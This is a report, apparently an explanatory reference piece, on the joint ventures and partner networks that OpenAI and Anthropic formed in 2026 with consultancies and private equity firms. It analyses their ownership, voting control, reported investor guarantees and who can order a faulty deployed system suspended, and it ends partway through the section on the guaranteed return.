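# Joint ventures between AI developers, consultancies and investors: structure, incentives and the oversight of deployment

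## What these ventures are and how they differ from other partnerships

In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each announced a new company to build AI systems inside other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The new companies are deployment ventures, meaning that a frontier developer and outside investors each own part of the company, and it builds on the developer's models. Many of the investors in these two ventures are private equity firms. OpenAI's venture is the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo). Anthropic's had no public name until July, when its founders introduced it as Ode with Anthropic, or Ode.

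Both exist because access to a model does not give a business a working system. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026), which announced the company that became Ode, gives the example of a group of physician practices. Its clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding and requests for insurers' approval. Any of them could ask Claude to draft a letter, but for the model to do this work for them, somebody has to connect it to the patient records, fit it into the software the staff already use, test it on the group's own cases and keep it running. Anthropic argues that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems lack the people to do this.

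OpenAI also says, in *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), that what large firms gain from AI is limited by how they build and run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), not by the intelligence of the model. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, made a similar point in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, describing a "big gap" between what AI can do and the value customers get from it. Both companies sell models, which gives them a reason to blame disappointing results on installation, and their plans to sell installation as well give them another. But the developers have invested a good deal of money on the basis of this diagnosis, which suggests that they believe it.

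### The parties

Large firms usually buy this kind of help from a consultancy, a business that sells advice and skilled labour. A consultancy that connects software to a client's data, tools and procedures is called a systems integrator. Many firms, such as Accenture and Capgemini, advise on strategy and then integrate the software. McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) work mainly with a client's leadership, though each has a technical arm.

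A private equity fund pools investors' money, buys companies or large stakes in them, and tries to sell them later at a profit. The businesses it wholly or partly owns are called its portfolio companies. They give an AI developer a ready-made list of prospective customers because, as Axios noted, many are mid-sized and short of technical staff, and a single investor has influence over dozens of them. In its launch announcement for DeployCo, OpenAI (2026) said that its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

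Forward deployed engineers do the building, and they work inside the customer's organisation for the length of a project. Anthropic had such a team before Ode, but there were limits on how large the team could grow.

Bain & Company, a consultancy, and Bain Capital, an investment firm, are separate businesses that have both invested in DeployCo. OpenAI lists Bain Capital among the "co-lead founding partners" and Bain & Company among the consulting firms that invested. A report that "Bain" has a stake could therefore refer to an owner of portfolio companies that might buy DeployCo's services, or to an adviser that might recommend them.

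### Four questions and five arrangements

Companies use the word "partner" for almost any commercial relationship, and "joint venture" for many. A reader can work out what two firms have actually agreed by asking four questions.

Who owns shares? A shareholder gains when the new company grows in value, while a firm with only a contract earns fees or discounts.

Whoever holds a majority of the voting shares usually controls a venture, but not always. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* defines control, in terms common in commercial contracts, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract or otherwise". A contract can therefore give control to a minority investor or take some of it away from a majority owner.

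Shareholders in a limited company can normally lose only what they put in, although special terms can shift losses from one shareholder to another. If the firms have no shared company, each bears its own losses plus any of the other's that it has promised to cover.

And who signs the customer's contract? That party owes the work, and the customer turns to it when the work is bad.

| Arrangement | Shares | Deciding vote | Losses | Customer's contract |
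|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reseller contract**: one firm sells another's product on to customers | No shared company | Each firm runs itself | Each bears its own | The reseller signs the sale |
| **Partner network**: a developer's standing programme to train, certify and support many outside firms | No shared company | Each firm runs itself; the developer sets the programme's rules | Each bears its own, plus any duty to cover the other | The outside firm signs for its services |
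| **Alliance**: a specific agreement between named firms to build or sell together | No shared company | Each firm runs itself | Each bears its own, as negotiated | Either firm or both, depending on the project |
| **Controlled subsidiary with outside investors** | One parent and several minority holders | The parent | Shareholders, up to their investment, unless special terms apply | Normally the subsidiary |
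| **Joint venture in the strict sense** | Two or more parents | No parent alone; major decisions need the others' consent | The parents, up to their investment, unless special terms apply | Normally the venture |

Only the last two arrangements, the controlled subsidiary and the strict joint venture, involve shares. They differ from each other only in how voting power is divided, which is the detail companies are least inclined to publish.

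### Partner networks and alliances

Anthropic opened the Claude Partner Network in March 2026, and the membership contract is public. Anthropic and each member remain independent contractors. The contract creates no partnership, joint venture or agency, and neither side can bind the other. "Anthropic Partner" refers only to membership of the programme. The contract gives members no right to resell Claude. Either side may leave on 30 days' notice, and either may make the same agreement with a competitor.

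The terms on losses are less even. A member must defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from the member's participation or from a project under the programme, except to the extent that Anthropic's own acts or omissions directly caused them. This duty to defend and pay is uncapped, while most other liability under the agreement is limited to $50,000 in total for each side. A consultancy in the network can therefore bear legal risk for Anthropic without holding any equity.

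In return, members get training, technical support and shared marketing, for which Anthropic has committed $100 million. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) describes three tiers for service firms. Select, the lowest, requires ten people with an active certification, two joint customers that have put Claude into production within the past 12 months, and one published customer story. Global Premier, the highest, requires 1,000 certified people, 100 such customers across at least three regions, and 15 published customer stories. New business that a member sends to Anthropic earns a separate credit and does not count towards the member's tier.

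More than 40,000 firms had applied by June, but far fewer are active. Haranas (2026), in *How Solution Providers Are ‘Exploring’ OpenAI And Anthropic Partnerships*, reported about 85,000 certifications across roughly 2,000 partner companies by late August.

The OpenAI Partner Network, which OpenAI (2026) announced in June, has the same basic form. OpenAI set aside $150 million for it and aims to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of the year. In CRN's *OpenAI's New Partner Network*, Colleen Kapase, who heads the programme, listed the uses of the money as preparing partners to do the work, delivering services, offsetting costs and funding marketing. OpenAI calls this "investing", but none of these uses is a purchase of shares. OpenAI's tiers differ from Anthropic's in that sales performance and joint selling count towards a firm's rank, alongside technical skill and deployment experience.

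Such a programme may or may not cover reseller contracts. OpenAI's is open to resellers as well as software developers and consulting firms, Channel Dive reported. Anthropic's membership agreement excludes resale, but many companies get Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network* page. This is similar to buying from a reseller, because the customer can buy the model from its cloud supplier without dealing with a consultant.

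OpenAI's Frontier Alliances, which date from February 2026, are more selective. They are multi-year partnerships with BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. Each firm is building a dedicated practice whose staff will hold OpenAI certifications. OpenAI supplies technical resources, advance knowledge of its product plans, and access to its product and research teams, and its own forward deployed engineers work beside the consultants. In the account McKinsey published, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the aim is to close the gap between what frontier AI can do and what businesses can deploy. OpenAI announced no shared company, so the partners have no joint shares to vote. It also did not specify who signs the contract with the customer, which probably varies among the four consultancies.

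The August 2026 agreement between IBM and OpenAI combines an alliance with a partner network. Under the alliance, IBM will put OpenAI's models into its consulting platform, and the two companies will create products for particular industries, including financial services, government and retail (Greiner, 2026, *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment*). IBM is also joining the OpenAI Partner Network, through which it will certify thousands of consultants and engineers. Greiner mentions no new company or exchange of shares. Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told her that such deals were becoming "table stakes" and that consulting firms were all "picking their horses".

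Some firms work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Accenture is one of OpenAI's four alliance partners and has been equipping tens of thousands of its staff with ChatGPT Enterprise. According to Anthropic, Accenture is also training 30,000 people on Claude. Smaller firms want the same freedom. Justin Copie, the chief executive of Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that betting his business on one of the two developers would be "a little short-sighted". An alliance or network membership allows a firm to work with both. A firm that owns shares in a company built on one developer's models can still do so, but it has a reason to prefer that developer.

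### DeployCo and Ode

DeployCo is a controlled subsidiary with outside investors. OpenAI says it owns a majority of the company and controls it. In its announcement, OpenAI also uses the phrases "committed partnership" and "standalone business unit" and promises that DeployCo will operate as an extension of OpenAI. Of these descriptions, majority ownership and control determine who has the deciding vote. OpenAI counts 19 partners in the venture and names 15 of them. Twelve are listed as founding or lead partners, and the other three are the consulting and integration firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. Because OpenAI owns more than half of the shares, each partner's stake is a minority stake.

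Two of the three consultancies that invested in DeployCo, McKinsey and Capgemini, are also Frontier Alliance partners, but the two groups differ. BCG and Accenture belong to the alliance but are not among the named investors, while Bain & Company is an investor but was not one of the original four alliance firms. OpenAI also distinguishes between the groups, saying that DeployCo will work "alongside" the alliance partners. The distinction matters somewhat to a McKinsey client, because its adviser now has both a contract with OpenAI and a separate financial interest in an OpenAI subsidiary.

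Ode is harder to classify. In the joint press release of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) and its partners described a "standalone entity" with Anthropic's engineering staff embedded in its team. Hellman & Friedman (2026), the private equity firm that founded Ode with Anthropic and the investment firm Blackstone, also called it "standalone" in July and listed the other investors: Apollo Global Management, General Atlantic, GIC, Goldman Sachs, Leonard Green & Partners and Sequoia Capital. Neither that release nor Anthropic's own announcement includes the size of anyone's stake or the voting rules. Ode is a joint venture in the strict sense if no founder can decide alone, and otherwise a subsidiary of the founder that can. The word "standalone" doesn't establish which it is, since OpenAI also uses it for a company it controls.

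Journalists have mostly called these companies joint ventures without settling whether the term strictly applies. Axios used it for both companies, and The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* was still using it in November. This is reasonable in ordinary business English, where a joint venture is any company that several firms set up together. The phrase appears in neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor Anthropic's.

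The description "joint ventures *with consultancies*" fits the two companies even less well. OpenAI runs DeployCo, and three consultancies hold minority stakes in it. No consulting firm is among Ode's announced investors, which are asset managers, a bank and a venture capital firm. Ode is itself a consultancy, built around Fractional AI, an AI services firm that was acquired in May 2026 and whose two founders are now Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. In August, Ode bought another consultancy, Casper Studios (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). OpenAI likewise agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to supply DeployCo with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

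Ode competes with other consultancies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street*, wrote that the new company put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic describes a division of labour in which the big integrators serve the largest enterprises and Ode serves mid-sized ones. This is plausible as a starting point, since many of the likely first customers are private equity holdings, but nothing in the announcement binds Ode to customers of a certain size. Anthropic also said that Ode would join the Claude Partner Network, whose members include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Anthropic partly owns Ode, whereas its partnerships with those three firms are contractual.

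### Two older cases

OpenAI had already formed one company that comes much closer to the strict definition. SoftBank (2025) announced SB OAI Japan in November 2025. The company sells Japanese businesses a package called Crystal intelligence, which combines OpenAI's products with installation and support. OpenAI owns 50 percent of it, and C Holdings owns the other 50 percent. SoftBank Corp. owns 51 percent of C Holdings, and its parent, SoftBank Group, owns 49 percent. Because C Holdings is the shareholder, the votes in SB OAI Japan are split equally between C Holdings and OpenAI.

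If votes follow shares, neither side can outvote the other, and each stands to bear half of the venture's losses. The announcement has no details of board seats or of what happens in a deadlock, and a casting vote for one side would change the classification. The arrangement for customers is clearer than in the newer ventures because SB OAI Japan itself markets the package and provides local support.

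SoftBank Corp. is also the venture's first customer. It agreed to use Crystal intelligence internally before the venture sold it to anyone else, and to share what it learned. In February, SoftBank (2026) described work with OpenAI's forward deployed engineers on the product's quality, security and readiness for use, along with a method of delivering it to other Japanese firms. Three months later, SoftBank Corp. became a founding partner of DeployCo. It therefore has a share, through C Holdings, in half of one OpenAI venture, and it holds a minority stake in another.

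Avanade is the older and more instructive precedent. In March 2000 Microsoft and Accenture, then still called Andersen Consulting, announced a joint venture and a wider alliance, which Accenture (2000) called a $1 billion pact. Microsoft was releasing Windows 2000 and, like AI developers today, needed a way into large companies and trained consultants to install its product. According to Directions on Microsoft's *Consulting Firms to Promote Windows 2000 Solutions* (2000), Microsoft put $385 million in cash into the new company, which targeted the world's 2,500 largest enterprises.

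By its tenth anniversary, Avanade (2010) was describing itself as majority-owned by Accenture, so the cash had not left Microsoft in charge. In a carbon reduction plan for its British business, Avanade describes itself in a single sentence as both a joint venture between Accenture and Microsoft and a majority-owned subsidiary of Accenture. Both can be true if "joint venture" is used in the looser sense. Under the strict definition, a majority owner with ordinary voting rights makes Avanade a controlled subsidiary, regardless of how it was founded.

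Avanade is majority-owned by a consultancy, Accenture, with cash from a software company, Microsoft. DeployCo has the same form with the roles reversed, since the model developer, OpenAI, holds the majority and consultancies are among those putting in cash. Avanade specialises in Microsoft's products, but Accenture also earns fees from installing other companies' technology, as its simultaneous work with OpenAI and Anthropic illustrates. An Accenture executive who thinks a client would do better with another supplier can therefore still charge for installing that supplier's technology. If OpenAI's executives, who control DeployCo, recommended another supplier, they would be sending the client to a competitor.

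## Ownership and control in the OpenAI and Anthropic ventures

### Shares, votes and residual control

A share in a company normally combines a claim on its profits with a vote on its decisions, but a company's founders can separate the two. Anthropic has done so with its own stock. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally but has no economic rights. Anthropic's co-founders hold this share through a company of their own, which gives them voting control, meaning enough votes to win an ordinary decision.

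In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart observed that no contract covers everything that might happen. A landlord and tenant may agree on the rent for a workshop for five years without settling whether anyone may knock down a wall. The landlord then decides about the wall. Grossman and Hart called the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open a residual right of control, and they defined the owner of an asset as the party that holds this right. The word "owner" is less exact in a company with many shareholders, because someone with 10% of the shares owns part of the company but may have no say in its decisions.

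Grossman and Hart's model also explains why firms care who has residual control. Two firms that work together each put in effort early on that no contract can specify, such as learning the other's procedures. When something unforeseen comes up later, they have to bargain over it, and the firm with residual control gets better terms because it can act without the other's agreement. Both firms expect this from the start, so the one with control puts in more effort and the other puts in less. A takeover therefore strengthens the buyer's incentives and weakens the seller's, and Grossman and Hart concluded that control should go to the firm whose effort matters more to the result.

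Contracts for AI systems leave much open, so deployment oversight, meaning the checks on a model's use after its release, depends on residual control, the right to decide what the contract doesn't settle. Suppose a venture has installed a medical coding system at a group of physician practices, and a new version of the model later begins to assign more expensive billing codes. The contract covers price, data protection and hours of service, but it probably doesn't settle whether the system should stop during an investigation, who pays for the investigation, or whether other customers with the same system should be told. Somebody has to decide within days. A claim on the venture's profits doesn't give an investor the right to make that decision, and votes help only if the investor has enough of them or can persuade others.

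Grossman and Hart asked which arrangement creates the most value for the firms that bargain with each other. Patients and insurers take no part in that bargaining, so the arrangement that is best for the firms may not put the most careful party in control.

### DeployCo's capital and votes

OpenAI has said publicly that it controls DeployCo. TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the 19 outside partners, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The other founding partners that OpenAI named are B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. The 19 also include the three consultancies and four partners whose names are not public. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* lists Dragoneer Investment Group among the backers, so Dragoneer could be one of the four. However, the article's account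 of Ode's funding is garbled, and it is not a strong source. OpenAI said the initial investment was more than $4 billion, to be used for expanding the business and buying other firms.

Most of the other terms come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. In April, Palyekar of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that DeployCo was a Delaware limited liability company (LLC), that OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each, and that the private equity investors would commit their money for five years. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither OpenAI nor the investors responded to its questions.

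If the company is an LLC, as reported, it is hard to judge from outside who controls it. Delaware law lets the members of an LLC write most of their own rules in a private agreement, which they don't have to file with the state. These rules include who votes on what, who appoints the managers and how far those managers owe duties to the minority. Cooley, which advised OpenAI, calls the company a "private-equity backed joint venture" in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026), which represented Advent and Bain, calls it a "multi-year committed partnership". Either phrase could apply whether the investors have extensive veto rights or almost none.

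Reports disagree about how much OpenAI itself may invest. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* says OpenAI will invest $500 million with an option to add up to $1.5 billion, for a total of up to $2 billion. Palyekar gives an initial $500 million and an option to add $1 billion, for a total of up to $1.5 billion. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5bn to PE-linked venture*, another summary of the Financial Times report, gives the same figures as Palyekar, as does The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet*, which appeared after the deal closed. The option reported by the Financial Times was therefore for $1 billion, and The Decoder seems to have mistaken the total for the additional amount. The other outlets' agreement doesn't independently confirm the sum, because they were largely repeating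 the same sources.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) put the OpenAI venture's valuation at roughly $10 billion in March, before the new money, and Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) gave the same figure at the launch in May. Adding the $4 billion of new money brings the valuation to $14 billion, of which the new money is about 29%. That percentage is calculated from press reports and depends on the assumptions used, and no party has disclosed it.

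| Assumption | Outside investors' share | Left for OpenAI and any staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion before the new money; only the outsiders' $4 billion is new | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| The same, and OpenAI buys $500 million of shares at the same price | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| The same, and OpenAI also uses its $1 billion option at that price | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| $10 billion is the value after all the money is in | 40.0% | 60.0% |

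All four results are consistent with OpenAI's statement that it owns a majority. In the first case, OpenAI would fall below half only if more than 21% of the company were set aside for employees, which would be a large share. OpenAI appears to hold around 70% of the shares, though its first $500 million in cash is only about 11% of the $4.5 billion the parties were to put in. DeployCo had hardly any business of its own in May, so the investors were presumably paying for its access to OpenAI's models, engineers and name, which OpenAI contributed in return for shares.

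Axios reported that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% a year and a cap on their profits, so their stake resembles a loan in some respects. Holding 29% of the shares therefore does not necessarily entitle an investor to 29% of the profits.

If OpenAI already has about 70% of the shares, it does not need super-voting shares to win an ordinary vote today, but they would matter if DeployCo raised more money. With one vote per share, outsiders could buy another $6 billion of new shares at the May price before OpenAI's holding fell to half. If OpenAI's shares carried ten votes each, a common ratio in American technology companies, it would keep a majority of the votes until it held less than about 9% of the shares. The actual ratio hasn't been reported, but any ratio above one would let DeployCo sell more shares before OpenAI lost control.

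The investors may still have some influence. crypto.news wrote that the private equity firms would receive board seats and "influence over deployment priorities" in exchange for their money. It attributed its account of the deal to the Financial Times, but neither Palyekar nor Private Equity Wire mentions board seats in summarising that newspaper's report. Investors of this size would normally get board seats, and a minority of seats would let TPG and the others question decisions but not block them. The claim about deployment priorities needs better evidence, because such influence could affect which customers DeployCo serves first and how quickly.

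### Who runs DeployCo, and the firms it is buying

OpenAI also influences DeployCo through the people who run it. Private Equity Wire reported that Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, would lead oversight of the management, and that some staff would be on loan from OpenAI. *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* (赵 [Zhao]), a Chinese-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the venture's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, previously led OpenAI's own team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers. Managers who come from the parent company, and may hope to return, are likely to follow its wishes without a vote.

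DeployCo's two acquisitions extend that control to engineers who used to work for independent firms. Tomoro is a London-based firm founded in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* described it as having in effect been OpenAI's unofficial deployment arm in Britain and Europe, and listed Tesco, Virgin Atlantic, Mattel and Red Bull as clients. OpenAI itself agreed to buy Tomoro, for an undisclosed price, and said the staff would join DeployCo after the deal closed, which The Next Web expected in the second half of 2026.

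The second purchase is Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, the data software company that made forward deployed engineers well known. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported in July that DeployCo was the buyer this time, and that the deal, which still needed regulatory approval, would take DeployCo's engineering staff into the hundreds. The parties did not disclose the terms of this deal either.

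While Tomoro was independent, its founders could tell a client that OpenAI's model was the wrong one for a task, or decline to install a system they thought unready, and OpenAI could only try to persuade them. Once the purchase closes, OpenAI gains the right to overrule them through DeployCo, though the engineers can still resign. Grossman and Hart's model predicts that founders who have lost control will put less effort into work that a contract cannot specify, such as pointing out a problem before it becomes serious. A good bonus scheme or a sense of professional duty might offset the effect.

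### Ode's capital and the missing figures

Anthropic has said less about Ode than OpenAI has about DeployCo. In its May press release, Anthropic (2026) named Goldman Sachs as one of the companies forming Ode, alongside Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. By July, Hellman & Friedman was listing Goldman Sachs with the other investors. The reported investments would explain the change, as Goldman Sachs is putting in about half as much as each of the three founders.

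Those investments are known only from press reports. Stocktwits' *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million. Contributions from General Atlantic and others bring the total to $1.5 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Making $200 Million Bet on New Enterprise Arm* had earlier put Anthropic's contribution at $200 million. The $300 million figure is more likely to reflect the final deal, because it was reported shortly before the expected announcement and The Next Web repeated it afterward.

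By calculation from these figures, each founder supplied 20% of the cash and Goldman Sachs 10%. The remaining $450 million, or 30%, would have come from Apollo, General Atlantic, GIC, Leonard Green and Sequoia. Pulse 2.0 reports that General Atlantic contributed $150 million, which would leave $300 million from the other four.

If votes were proportional to cash invested, Anthropic would have 20% of them and could do very little alone. With Blackstone's support it would have 40%, and with Goldman Sachs's as well, exactly half, which is still short of a majority. The three founders together would have 60%. The financial investors could outvote Anthropic on any decision if they agreed.

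However, votes may not be proportional to cash invested. DeployCo is a good reason to doubt that they are, because OpenAI seems to have received most of its shares there for things other than money. Anthropic is also contributing engineers, a well-known name and a close connection to Claude's development. If its partners had credited it with shares for these contributions at the price the investors paid, a credit of $900 million would have brought it to exactly half, or $1.2 billion of a company worth $2.4 billion. That credit is small compared with the $10 billion valuation that DeployCo's investors accepted before they put any money in. Nothing published shows that Anthropic received such credit, but its 20% share of the cash is weak evidence about its share of Ode, and even weaker evidence about its votes.

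Ode's management differs from DeployCo's. Its chief executive, Chris Taylor, came from Fractional AI, not from Anthropic or the private equity firms. He presumably has more independence from Anthropic than a manager on loan from it would, although Anthropic engineers work within his team. Millward (2026) reported in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Ode bought Casper Studios for its experience in fitting Claude into the software that customers already use. The parties did not disclose the price (Dina 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*).

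Anthropic's stock market filing was the most promising place to look for the missing figures, but its cover pages, which explain at length who controls Anthropic, do not mention Ode. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed the same day. It lists contracts covering, among other things, employee share plans, severance, directors' pay, office leases, a loan facility, a chip lease, and financing from Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, but none with Ode or its investors.

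The most likely reason is the size of the investment. American securities rules require a company to file contracts that are material to its business, and $300 million is less than 1% of the $42 billion commitment in the Broadcom agreement. The exhibits also list Anthropic's subsidiaries, but the rules let a company omit minor ones, so Anthropic could control Ode even if it is not listed. Anthropic's stake and its right to appoint directors remain unconfirmed.

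Anthropic's accounts are a better test of whether it controls Ode. If it does, American accounting rules will normally require it to include all of Ode's revenue and costs with its own. If it has only significant influence, which is presumed when a company holds about 20% or more of the votes, it will normally report its share of Ode's profit or loss as a single item.

### The planned venture with Hg

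Anthropic may soon have a second venture of this kind. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays an October report in the Financial Times that Anthropic was planning a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm. The newspaper's unnamed sources expected the consultancy to open by the end of 2026, with offices in London and Berlin. Both companies declined to comment. The consultancy was still a plan on 23 October, and the evidence does not show that it has launched.

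Like Ode, the new company would place engineers and consultants inside businesses, including those that Hg's funds own. It would mainly target software companies that sell to other businesses. Anthropic has worked with Hg's portfolio companies since 2024, and Hg already employs about 150 AI specialists to help them. One of the newspaper's sources expected the consultancy to work alongside that team rather than replace it.

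Stanciuc calls the planned company "independent", but like "standalone", the term doesn't specify how votes would be divided. Nobody has reported how Anthropic and Hg would divide the shares. If they held equal shares and votes, the company would be a joint venture in the strict sense, like the one OpenAI and SoftBank set up in Japan.

The source of Hg's money could make this venture slightly easier to follow than Ode. Anthropic would pay from its own balance sheet, while Hg would invest through the funds it manages, including the London-listed HgCapital Trust, which reports its holdings to shareholders. If the stake were large enough for the trust to describe separately, its reports might include a valuation of the consultancy and a rough idea of its ownership.

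### What each developer can order

OpenAI can instruct DeployCo as a parent company instructs a subsidiary. In the case of the medical coding system, it could tell DeployCo to suspend every installation that uses the new version of the model, send engineers to test each one, and notify all the customers. It would not need a contract clause to do any of this. If DeployCo's managers refused, OpenAI could normally replace them.

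The private LLC agreement may contain exceptions. Minority investors commonly ask for a veto over a sale of the company, the creation of new classes of shares, and dealings between the company and its parent. DeployCo's investors have a strong interest in dealings with the parent because the price DeployCo pays for OpenAI's models would affect its profits. These vetoes would not ordinarily stop OpenAI from suspending a faulty system, but an investor could object that a long suspension was protecting OpenAI's reputation at DeployCo's expense. Because of the guaranteed return, a suspension could also cost OpenAI money.

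OpenAI's majority control lets it carry out decisions easily, whether they are careful or careless. If an engineer at DeployCo wanted to pause a system and OpenAI preferred to keep it running, OpenAI would prevail. The outside investors could complain but, on the reported terms, could not outvote it. Customers and regulators do at least know which company had the power to decide.

Anthropic's position depends on unpublished facts about Ode. If it holds a majority of the votes, it can do everything OpenAI can do. If it doesn't, it has to rely on its contracts with Ode or on its partners' consent. In the coding case, Ode's managers would make the first decision, and they might well suspend the system without being asked. Residual control matters if they are unwilling to do so, perhaps because one of Ode's investors owns the customer. Anthropic could then ask the board to intervene, but would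 need Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman or some of the other investors to agree.

Shared control tends to make a company cautious about starting something, because several parties have to consent. If Ode's founders each had a veto over entering a risky field of work, the most cautious of them would set the policy. But once a system is running, doing nothing leaves it in use, so if a suspension required everyone's agreement, the least worried founder could prevent it. A company with shared control could therefore be stricter than DeployCo about approving a system but slower to withdraw one.

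The parties can correct this with a contract that lets any one of them order a temporary suspension but requires a joint decision to restart. The agreements between Anthropic and Ode are private, so Anthropic may already have such a right. It may also have negotiated specific duties, such as reporting incidents or testing each new version of a model before customers receive it. Such duties work well for events the lawyers foresaw, but no contract can list every way a coding system might go wrong, so someone must still hold the residual right to decide in cases the contract does not cover.

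### Whether supplying the model is power enough

A sceptic could argue that the focus on votes is misplaced, because Ode cannot work without Claude and Anthropic decides who may use Claude. Grossman and Hart's theory partly supports this. In their terms, the model is an asset over which Anthropic has residual control, whatever its stake in Ode. A supplier that can stop a company's business overnight hardly needs to win a board vote. Anthropic would have the same power over any consultancy that relied on Claude, even if it held no shares in it.

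The strength of this argument depends on whether Ode can build on other developers' models and what it would cost to do so. By threatening to withdraw Claude, Anthropic can make Ode accept safety conditions that cost no more than Ode would lose without access to Claude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth $10 million to Ode if it uses Claude and $8 million if Ode has to rebuild it on another model. Ode will accept the conditions if they cost less than $2 million and switch if they cost more. If its contracts or the technology prevent it from switching, it will accept conditions costing up to the full $10 million.

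Even if Ode is free to switch models, switching will be harder on some projects than on others. A system in daily use at a hospital has connections, tests and staff routines that Ode's engineers built around Claude, and replacing the model means checking all of them again. Ode's acquisition of Casper Studios, with its expertise in Anthropic's products, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers in Ode's team also make switching harder. A new project has much less to rebuild. Anthropic's power as a supplier should therefore be greatest over systems that are already running, where oversight after release needs it, and weaker over Ode's decision about what to build next. If Ode could not use other models at all, Anthropic would have considerable power over both.

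Still, refusing to supply a model stops the system but gives Anthropic no authority to tell Ode's engineers to retest it, add a human check or inform other customers. Anthropic can ask for those things in return for continued supply, but Ode will then weigh how likely Anthropic is to carry out its threat to cut off Claude. The threat is easy to believe if a system is helping somebody commit a serious crime or putting patients' lives at risk, but much harder to believe if a coding system overcharges by 3%. In that case, cutting off Claude would leave the physicians without a tool they depend on, cost Anthropic revenue and reduce the value of its investment in Ode, so Taylor and his colleagues could reasonably guess that Anthropic would not do it.

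Most faults in business software are more like the 3% overcharge than the emergency. To get one fixed, a supplier without votes has to persuade Ode's managers or find a contract clause that applies. OpenAI can also withhold its models from DeployCo, but it has little need to threaten this, because it can tell DeployCo's managers to correct the fault and keep the rest of the system running.

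## The guaranteed return and the pressure it creates

OpenAI has reportedly guaranteed DeployCo's private equity investors a minimum return of 17.5% a year, which could give OpenAI a reason to hurry deployment. OpenAI can order DeployCo to suspend a faulty system, but it would also have to cover the shortfall if DeployCo earned too little. Journalists learned of the guarantee from unnamed sources, and OpenAI's launch announcement does not mention it.

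### Shares, loans and guarantees

An ordinary shareholder has a residual claim, which is a share of what is left after the company has paid everyone else. A lender has a fixed claim to an agreed amount on agreed dates, and can sue if the company doesn't pay. Preferred shares fall between the two. They usually carry a stated yearly dividend, which the company must pay before it pays ordinary shareholders anything. If the company is short of money, it can normally skip the preferred dividend without defaulting, though under many agreements it then owes the missed amount later.

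A stated return can also come with a guarantee, which is a promise to pay it even if the company earns too little. Suppose an investor puts $100 into preferred shares with a stated return of 17.5%, and the company earns nothing that year. If the terms only entitle the investor to be paid before other shareholders, the investor collects nothing. If the parent company has guaranteed the return, it owes the investor $17.50 from its own funds.

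### What the reporting supports

Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) described the offer in March, while the talks were still going on. Two people familiar with the talks said the offer included a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%, well above what preferred instruments typically pay. Sources also told Reuters that the investors would rank ahead of other partners in the venture and have protection against losses.

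In April, the Financial Times' *OpenAI in talks to commit up to $1.5bn to private-equity joint venture* reported that OpenAI had guaranteed 17.5% a year to private equity backers who would invest for five years. One person with knowledge of the plans called this "a floor" and expected the actual return to be much higher. After the deal closed, Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) reported that the backers could leave after five years with "a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI". It also reported that their profits were capped, but its reporter had not learned at what level.

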